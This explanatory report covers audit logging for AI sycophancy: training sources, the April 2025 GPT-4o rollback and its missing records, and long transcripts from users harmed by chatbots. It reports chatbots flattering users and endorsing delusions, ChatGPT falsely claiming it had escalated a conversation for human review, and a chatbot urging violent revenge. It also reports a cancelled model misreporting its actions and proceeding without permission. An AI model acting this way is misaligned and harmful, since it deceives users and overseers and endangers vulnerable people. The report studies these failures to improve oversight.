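# Audit Logging for Sycophancy and Other Behavioural Failures in AI Systems

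## What an audit log is and why sycophancy is hard to record

An audit log is a time-stamped record of events in a computer system, which an organisation keeps so that someone can later check what happened. Banks keep them for payments, and hospitals for access to patient files. Companies that run AI chatbots keep them too, mostly to find technical faults and intrusions. The logs are much less useful for behavioural failures, in which nothing malfunctions but the system doesn't behave as its developer says it should.

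Sycophancy is a behavioural failure in which an AI system tends to seek a user's approval by agreeing, praising or validating when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. A chatbot is being sycophantic when it calls a hopeless business plan brilliant, or drops a correct answer because the user objected. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, four days after release because the new version flattered users and endorsed delusional statements. Anyone investigating such a case afterwards has to establish what the system produced, what text it was working from, and who approved the version in use.

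### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This picking, called sampling, is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on two runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is.

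The text that goes into the model is much longer than the user's question. The company running the chatbot puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. Many products add memory, which is information about the user from earlier conversations. The software then adds the conversation so far, which it typically resends with every new message. The answer also depends on the exact version of the model, which a company can change without renaming the product.

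A reviewer who has the question, the answer and the model's name may still lack the part of the input that made the answer sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then put personal-advice questions to five models, with and without context from these conversations. A memory profile distilled from the student's conversations raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, and Llama 4 Scout's rate changed with the raw conversations but not with the profile. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history and found more sycophancy with the memory systems, much of it arising in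 the step that extracts the memories.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on example instructions with good answers, and then, usually, on human preferences. In the last stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its scores become a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the people comparing answers prefer ones that agree with them, the reward signal will favour agreement.

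Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a question in which the user holds a false belief, and let *p* be the chance that the model endorses the belief before preference training. When the training pressure β is weak, the change in that chance is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

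The sign of the change depends only on which kind of answer scores better on average. Its size also depends on how close *p* is to 0.5, through the factor *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.21 when *p* is 0.3 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so a model that almost never endorsed the belief hardly changes.

However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage and found sycophancy largely in place before the preference stage, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished two forms of sycophancy. Every model trained only on raw text already deferred to claims in the question. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent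 in those models but appeared in every later version. These are small models, and commercial systems may differ, but a developer that documents only its preference training could easily miss where sycophancy began.

### Four kinds of record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, the customer follows the advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell her that the product does not suit her income. Suppose she had also told the chatbot that she badly wanted the house, and it had encouraged her. Four kinds of record could be relevant to her complaint.

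Engineers use an *operational log* to see whether the service is working. Her question might appear as a single line giving the time, the model's name, 800 input tokens, 300 output tokens, a duration of two seconds and a normal finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft industry format for such entries, requires the type of operation, the provider's name and, if the operation failed, an error type. It recommends recording the temperature, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. The messages and the system prompt are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

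The *conversation transcript* is the text of her messages and the chatbot's replies. Companies may store it separately from the record of the event. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own chatbots, records the date, the user's ID and a transcript number in the audit event and stores the chat text elsewhere. An administrator can set the retention period for that text, the time before it is deleted, to zero days. The audit event then remains, but the transcript it refers to no longer exists.

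An *audit trail* is an ordered, protected record that links technical events to the human decisions behind them. For the bank, it would identify the model version serving customers that day, the prompt template and sampling settings, the group of customers with access, the person who approved the release, and any emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues observe that many organisations have this information only scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Vendors use the term "audit log" for a narrower record. Microsoft's events show that someone updated a chatbot and what they changed, but Microsoft lists no field for the reason or for an approval.

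The *incident record* documents when the bank learned of the complaint, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, whether they decided to roll back, patch or suspend the chatbot, and what they still had to do.

The bank can read the cheering in the transcript, but it needs the audit trail to date the new prompt template that may have brought it on. The trail alone would give no sign that anything went wrong. Even all four records together would not prove the cause. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail establishes the order of events but not that one event caused another. To test that, the bank would need a replay, which means running the logged conversation again, unchanged or with one element altered, to see how the response varies.

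### Why sycophancy leaves no ordinary trace

An outage is easy to log. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 97 queries failed because the service was unavailable or took longer than a minute. The software displayed an apology each time, and the researchers could count the failures. A clearly forbidden output, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, doesn't produce an error code, but a reader can usually recognise it from the answer alone. A provider can therefore write a rule against it or build a classifier, an automated grader that labels messages. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants include a flag for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) and another for attacks hidden in documents, but none of the common fields in its documentation covers agreement or flattery.

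Monitoring software registers a sycophantic answer as a success. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, notes that a request counts as successful if it returns "200 OK", the web's standard success code, in acceptable time, regardless of the answer's content. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert went off and the failure surfaced through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One independent researcher assembled this small collection, which covers many kinds of failure besides sycophancy, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often failures are silent.

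Bajaj's distinction between incidental and structural blindness is more useful than the figure. Blindness is incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has installed the right monitor, and structural if no analysis of those signals could reveal it. An operational log without text is structurally blind to sycophancy, because a flattering answer and an honest one can have the same length, speed and status code. Storing the text makes many cases detectable, but not all.

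Sycophancy is also hard to record because it depends on what the user believes and wants. "Yes, resign" may be sound advice to one person and flattery to another who has already made a bad decision and wants approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give an example in which a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's statement but tells them what they hoped to hear, so a classifier looking for agreement with the user's words would mark it as disagreement. Advice on personal matters seldom has a correct answer to check against, and telling sycophancy from justified agreement generally takes a controlled comparison.

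Sycophancy can also build up over many turns. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) put models through ten rounds of persistent objections and found them significantly more likely to adopt the user's position in a debate as the rounds went on. In a second test, the models increasingly went along with what the user wanted at that moment, against the user's long-term goal. Each concession may look reasonable by itself. But the OpenTelemetry format records each model call as a separate entry and includes a conversation ID only when one is available. Someone who samples single entries without the message history could read the ninth reply without knowing what came before it.

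Users are also unlikely to complain about sycophancy. In three experiments with 2,405 US participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality than answers that challenged them, and were about 13% more inclined to return. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Such a model would therefore do well on star ratings, return visits and complaint counts, which companies commonly treat as signs of quality.

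User complaints are an unreliable way to detect failures, even when users are unhappy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a further passage, which explains that the company's evaluations missed the problem and that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported (Willison (2025)). Such controls are reasonable, but a user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to report anything, so under rules like these the conversations that most need review are among the hardest for engineers to access.

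### Who holds which records

The *provider* develops the AI system and the *deployer* puts it to use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT; in the mortgage case the deployer is the bank, and the provider is the company that supplied its underlying model. A *reviewer* is anyone who judges a record, whether company staff, an outside auditor or a court's expert. A *regulator* may do the same with legal powers behind it. Arrangements vary by contract and country, but the usual division is roughly this:

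| Party | Normally holds | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model versions, training records, test results, release approvals; conversations on its own products | The deployer's reasons and approvals; what the user did afterwards |
| Deployer | Its own system prompt, settings and approvals; transcripts, if it keeps them | Details of the model's training; sometimes any notice that the model has changed |
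| User | The visible conversation; knowledge of their own beliefs and of what followed | The system prompt, the exact model version, other users' cases |
| Outside reviewer | Whatever one of the other parties hands over | A way of knowing what is missing |
| Regulator | Complaints and required filings; more once it demands documents | Routine sight of conversations and internal decisions |

Ojewale and colleagues stress that no single organisation controls a model's whole lifecycle, so an investigator usually has to join records from several, and these joins are weak points. Bajaj lists unannounced updates by an upstream provider as a separate failure type, in which a deployer's chatbot behaves differently although the deployer has changed nothing. The user also knows what they believed before the conversation started, which may not appear in any company's log.

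Outsiders have the least information. Four former US government technologists wrote the Georgetown brief three months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and they still listed as open questions who had authorised the release, which safety metrics the company had applied and what internal reports of sycophancy existed. Any answers would be mainly in OpenAI's own files.

An organisation that wants its records to be useful in such a case has to decide what to record, since the text of conversations is both the most revealing material and the most private. It also has to decide what else reviewers need to reach a judgement, and how long to keep the records, given that the mortgage customer complained months after the chatbot's release. Finally, it has to decide who may act on the records, whether by stopping a release, warning the users affected or compelling a company to open its files.

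## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025: which records existed and which were missing

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is one of the best documented cases of sycophancy in a commercial product. OpenAI published a short explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a much longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. All three are narratives and do not include the underlying test results and messages.

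### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The release note, quoted by the technology site BGR, mentioned memory, science problems and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Users began complaining almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law cites a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

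OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and other internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night staff made a quick change to the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid destabilising the service.

The date of a conversation from that week therefore doesn't establish which system produced it. On the Friday, a user might still have had the old model. On the Monday, two people using the service at the same moment might have reached different models, one of them running with a system prompt less than a day old. People in OpenAI's pre-launch trial had used the update even earlier, on dates the company has not given.

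The rollback did not clearly end the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG, which dated from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its posts described the restored model as more balanced, which may be true compared with HH. But a reviewer who found "rolled back on 29 April" in an incident record would probably be wrong to conclude that the problem was fixed that day.

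### The suspected cause

OpenAI makes an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them into one model. The candidate changes for April included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

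Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores on average 2 points more than a flattering one under the old training process. Three changes each improve the product in some way, but each cuts that lead by 0.8 points. With any one of them, the honest answer still leads by 1.2 points and a test finds nothing alarming. With all three, the lead is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so training now favours flattery. Real effects may not add up this simply, but the example shows why good results from separate tests would not have ruled out sycophancy in the combined model.

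OpenAI has varied in how much it blames the feedback buttons. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that met on the Monday similarly found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its longer, more cautious post, OpenAI calls its view an "early assessment", says each change "may have played a part", and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The longer post does not list the system message among the causes.

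These explanations could all be partly right, but they call for different repairs. Staff can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, but fixing a badly weighted reward signal requires training the model again. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to compare models trained with every combination of the changes, which for three changes means eight versions. It may already have had some of what it needed, since its engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. If the company kept those versions and a record of what went into each, it could run the same prompts through all of them. It has not published such a comparison.

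Nobody outside OpenAI can do it instead. HH was on general release for only a few days, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its release notes. Even developers who kept good logs may have trouble dating the change. They could reach ChatGPT's current model under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". That name points to whichever version is newest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, so a log that stored only the name would not show when the model changed.

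### What the company knew before launch

OpenAI had four sources of evidence about HH. One was *offline evaluations*, in which a model answers fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, including those from tests of behaviour. But none of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, included an instruction to avoid it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. A method for measuring sycophancy already existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

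*Safety evaluations* could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. A model that flattered well-meaning users could pass all of these tests.

The company then ran *A/B tests*, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This was weak evidence that HH was a better model, because thumbs-up votes had helped to train it and were also among the measures in the tests. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery alone could have raised its scores.

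Finally, experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on what they objected to. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

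The two versions may be compatible if the discussion took place outside the formal testing or began for another reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give a date for the channel, but Slack messages are dated, so the company could easily settle the matter.

OpenAI describes the launch decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks.

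Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. Testers whose job is to find fault with new models may well find something odd about most of them. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The testers' doubts about HH were not much of a warning if they had raised similar doubts about the others and those had gone well, but deserved far more weight if HH was the only one they disliked. To tell which was the case, a reviewer would need the testers' notes on the earlier updates as well as the file on HH.

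### The records a reviewer would ask for

An outside reviewer would want at least the five records in the table to judge the launch and the response to it. A full audit trail would cover more kinds of events.

| Record | What OpenAI has disclosed | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Each component change and its separate test | Three kinds of change; each looked beneficial alone | The complete list, the reward weights, the scores, any tests of combinations |
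| Testers' objections | A summary: the behaviour felt slightly off | Their own words, the dates, how many objected, who read the objections |
| Approver and reasons | The main reason: positive signals from users in the trial | Names, any dissent, the threshold for release |
| Exposure by date | Dates of rollout and rollback; about 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT as a whole | Dates and size of the A/B tests; number of users on each version and system prompt |
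| Trigger for rollback | Two days of monitoring, including user feedback | Which signal was decisive, how strong it was, who gave the order |

The testers' own words matter because "slightly off" is the company's summary, written after the failure. The approver would have had little reason to stop the release if a tester had written "too chatty", but a very good reason if the comment had been "it agrees with everything, including delusions". The amount of time the testers had also matters. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, but nobody has shown whether this affected HH.

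Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they do not identify who authorised its release.

OpenAI could have improved its records most easily by writing down, before the launch, what would trigger a rollback. A note on 24 April might have listed the testers' doubts, the reason for launching anyway, and the observation that would make the company reverse the update, such as a certain rate of validating replies in a daily sample. Loud public complaints seem to have strongly influenced the actual decision. The flattery was crude enough to be funny, and a subtler version might have stayed in service much longer.

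OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. OpenAI did not mention the emails in either of its posts. At the time, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not have known how common such conversations were.

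Georgetown Law also asks what testing confirmed that the repairs had worked, and how OpenAI told affected users that they had been reading sycophantic replies.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the longer post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" trial, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Readers can partly check these promises against later documents.

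The sycophancy evaluation appeared within about three months, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-4o's successor. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI measured this on a random sample of single responses, which would tend to miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

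OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the test results, the improvement may partly reflect the model having learned what the grader rewards. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that subtler flattery is a real improvement for now, but warns that training against one visible misbehaviour may teach a model to hide it. Independent testing partly supports both OpenAI and its critics. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT running GPT-5 pushed back more and was less sycophantic than with GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

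In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for how its models respond to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the updated model of 3 October and for the version of 15 August, which OpenAI had launched before the tests existed. On deliberately difficult conversations, the August version complied with policy 50.7% of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health, compared with 97.6% and 92.6% for the October version. This is a good reason to preserve old model versions, since a company can later test them for failures it didn't know to look for at the time.

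Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported different scores for the same August version, 68.8% on emotional reliance and 25.1% on mental health. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. A record of a test result therefore needs to include both the test version and the model version.

The same addendum is the nearest thing to a public record of a decision to launch a model with a known behavioural weakness. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on mental health (88.3% against 94.4%) and on emotional reliance (94.5% against 98.6%). OpenAI disclosed these regressions and released the model anyway. It noted that the new model still beat the August version and that early measurements on real traffic were too uncertain to confirm a decline on emotional reliance. OpenAI published far less when it launched HH, and the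 decision to release GPT-5.1 Instant may have been sound. But the addendum doesn't give a threshold below which OpenAI would have held the model back, or name who approved the release.

It also has no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no entry for sycophancy in its contents, although it describes a more demanding test of emotional reliance and mental health, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and graders check every reply. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders cannot use these two documents to compare later models with the figure of 0.052.

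OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch. The cancellation doesn't establish that the company would also block a model for flattery that customers enjoyed.

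OpenAI has also become better at communicating model changes. Around the time of the rollback, The Decoder reported, OpenAI said that it lacked the research methods to track and describe subtle changes in behaviour, and that updating a model was an "artisanal, multi-person effort". By February 2026, its release notes included an entry for a GPT-5.2 Instant update, whose tone users should find "more measured and grounded". OpenAI also published a safety document for a set of changes to a later model, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which included separate tests for teenage users.

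### How far to trust the company's account

Several of OpenAI's admissions are probably true because they were against its interest, including that it had overruled its own testers and had no release test for sycophancy. It is harder to trust that the account is complete, because the company chose what to include and was facing five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. The newspaper's version also has weaknesses, since some employees spoke anonymously and others with the company's approval, months after the events.

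Commercial pressure on such decisions has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won. The public would learn that a later launch had been decided on the same measure only if OpenAI or its employees chose to reveal it.

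Outside access to the company's files would reduce this dependence. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. On 16 November 2026 the company announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for working on its premises, talking to employees, handling disputes and publication.

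## Long transcripts from harmed users: what single messages leave out

Outsiders do not always need a company's records to study chatbot conversations, because users can share their own. Some people who became deluded while using a chatbot have shared transcripts covering weeks or even years. These contain patterns that a reviewer could not find by sampling single messages.

### The Brooks transcript

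Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had used ChatGPT for years, mainly as a better search engine. In May 2025, shortly after the GPT-4o rollback, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new mathematical framework and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. The belief lasted about three weeks. He later gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, according to DT Next's reprint of the newspaper's analysis, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

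Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January after four years, also read the conversations in full, with Brooks's permission. Nolan (2025) describes his findings in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, it told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI. It also said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was now marked as a high-severity incident awaiting human review. These claims were false, but Adler found them so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left. The company confirmed that it had not.

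A transcript can therefore contain false evidence about the company's conduct. A lawyer who read only those messages might conclude that OpenAI had known about the danger from that day. To check, a reviewer needs a separate record of what the software did, including any report it sent to another system. If that record is complete and contains no report, the chatbot's claim was false.

Brooks himself wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, described the psychological harm in detail and enclosed excerpts. Adler found that the replies were largely generic or misdirected. Staff offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

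Adler also says that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. He had left OpenAI by the time of the conversation, so he says this as a well-informed outsider. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved "an earlier version of ChatGPT", which it did not specify, and that it had since improved responses to people in distress.

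### Requests for a reality check

Brooks had doubts throughout. ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real as he kept asking for confirmation, according to a summary of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast's website. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of the storytelling in the transcript, found that whenever he wanted a reality check, ChatGPT introduced a new storyline that encouraged him to continue.

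This rough summary of the conversation, drawn from these accounts, leaves out most of the three weeks. Brooks asks an innocuous question and gets an enthusiastic answer. As his idea develops, he asks whether the chatbot is just hyping him up, and it assures him that the idea is real. He asks for proof of practical uses, and it runs simulations in which their method cracks standard encryption. Soon the conversation is about an imminent danger to the world's technological infrastructure. When he finally concludes that the chatbot has misled him, it tells him it has reported itself.

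Most of these replies would pass a quick review. Enthusiasm is a common teaching style, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the idea is can't tell whether a message is wrong to call it real. The simulation looks like technical work, and warning someone about weak encryption seems responsible. A reviewer might even rate the promise to report the conversation as good for safety.

Reading ChatGPT's reassurances to Brooks in order shows that it treated each one as established in the next. The simulation that was supposed to settle his doubts also came from ChatGPT, the system he was doubting. One reassurance could have been an isolated error, but more than fifty indicate that ChatGPT gave the same answer whatever the merits of the idea, so asking it was not a real test. A reviewer can see this only by collecting Brooks's questions from the whole conversation and comparing the replies.

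Brooks broke free with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, which had taken no part in the earlier exchanges. This was a little like a replay, but both the model and the conversation history changed, so it can't show which made the difference. The history could well matter. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurdity (Longreads' extract from the Times analysis, 2025). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in longer chats.

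### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger collection of logs, from 19 users. The researchers obtained them partly through a survey for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically and partly through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for such people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, and a similar number had discussed at length whether the AI was sentient.

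The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 labels and reduced them to 28, covering sycophancy, relationships, delusions, mental health and harm. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 on each label that applied to its sender. They counted a label as present if the message scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some labels, including those on violence and self-harm.

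To check the model, the researchers took 20 messages for each label, half chosen from those the model had given that label and half at random. Three of them judged each message without seeing how the model had labelled it. The table gives results for the labels closest to sycophancy and false claims. The rates are averaged over users so that the heaviest users don't dominate them.

| What the chatbot does | Share of its messages | Labels upheld by most human raters |
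|---|---|---|
| Affirms or endorses the user's views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implies that it is sentient or has feelings | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claims to understand the user as nobody else does | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
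| Dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | No examples in the check |

The figures for affirmation and sentience look fairly solid, but the figure for grand significance, the closest measure of special insight, does not. If human raters rejected the label as often in the full logs as they did in the check, the true rate would be nearer 12% than 37.5%, although 13 messages are far too few to calculate a proper correction. The human raters were not always right either. Two of the three saw no misrepresentation of ability in a message in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth, and the researchers later thought those two were probably wrong.

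Across all labels, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.566. The model missed few true cases but applied many labels that people rejected. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

They also report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though elsewhere in the paper they put it at more than 80%. Either figure is hard to interpret because it includes accurate summaries of what the user said, which a good therapist also gives, and affirmation that may have been deserved.

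The 2.7% for dismissing counterevidence is misleading in a different way, because it is a share of all chatbot messages, most of which had no counterevidence to dismiss. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted their beliefs about AI sentience. The chatbot rejected the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The useful figure would be the share of user doubts that the chatbot dismissed, which requires pairing each doubt with the reply.

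The researchers checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the model had flagged, and confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of 81 and violent thoughts in 82 of 133. They did not check all the chatbots' replies this way. The paper reports in one place that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but gives the figure as 17% in another. In the validation sample, people upheld only 3 of 10 labels for facilitating violence. Some replies were clearly dangerous. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him.

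### Escalation and length

The labelling model saw each message with only the three before it, so the percentages contain little information about escalation. The researchers found escalation by reading the transcripts. One user started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay, grew attached to one of its characters, had the chatbot play the part, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. It would be hard to identify the first bad message in either history.

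Moore and colleagues did measure some links between messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

They also found that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. This doesn't establish that romance kept people talking. When a fraction *f* of a conversation of *L* messages is complete, *L*(1 − *f*) messages remain. If *f* is the same for two messages, only *L* can differ, so the comparison is essentially between long and short conversations. The researchers allow that romantic talk may prolong conversations, or that long conversations may give it more time to develop.

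### What to keep together

These cases are a strong argument for storing whole conversations in their original order. Storing only the messages that a classifier flags could protect privacy and save money, but in Brooks's case it might have preserved the alarming later messages and lost the innocuous beginning, along with most of the fifty reassurances. Few people will read whole conversations, though. The Brooks transcript takes more than 70 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Automated labels can direct a reviewer to the passages worth reading, as long as the surrounding text has been kept.

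ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch whenever a user edits an earlier message or asks for another answer. Moore and colleagues had to choose one path through each tree. That is reasonable for counting labels, but if a user kept regenerating an answer until the chatbot agreed, the earlier refusals would be on the omitted branches.

Some of the evidence is in other conversations. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it over time. Someone who opened one of the later conversations would find the persona already in place and might blame the model for inventing it. Half of the conversations in the study had 14 messages or fewer, but one user had 984 conversations. The log therefore needs a way to link a user's sessions.

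Memory also links sessions. Its contents change, so a company would have to save what it contained when the model produced each reply, because a copy made after a complaint could be quite different. ChatGPT's exports also include some messages that users never see, typically system, tool or context messages, which can influence the visible reply. The researchers left these out of their analysis.

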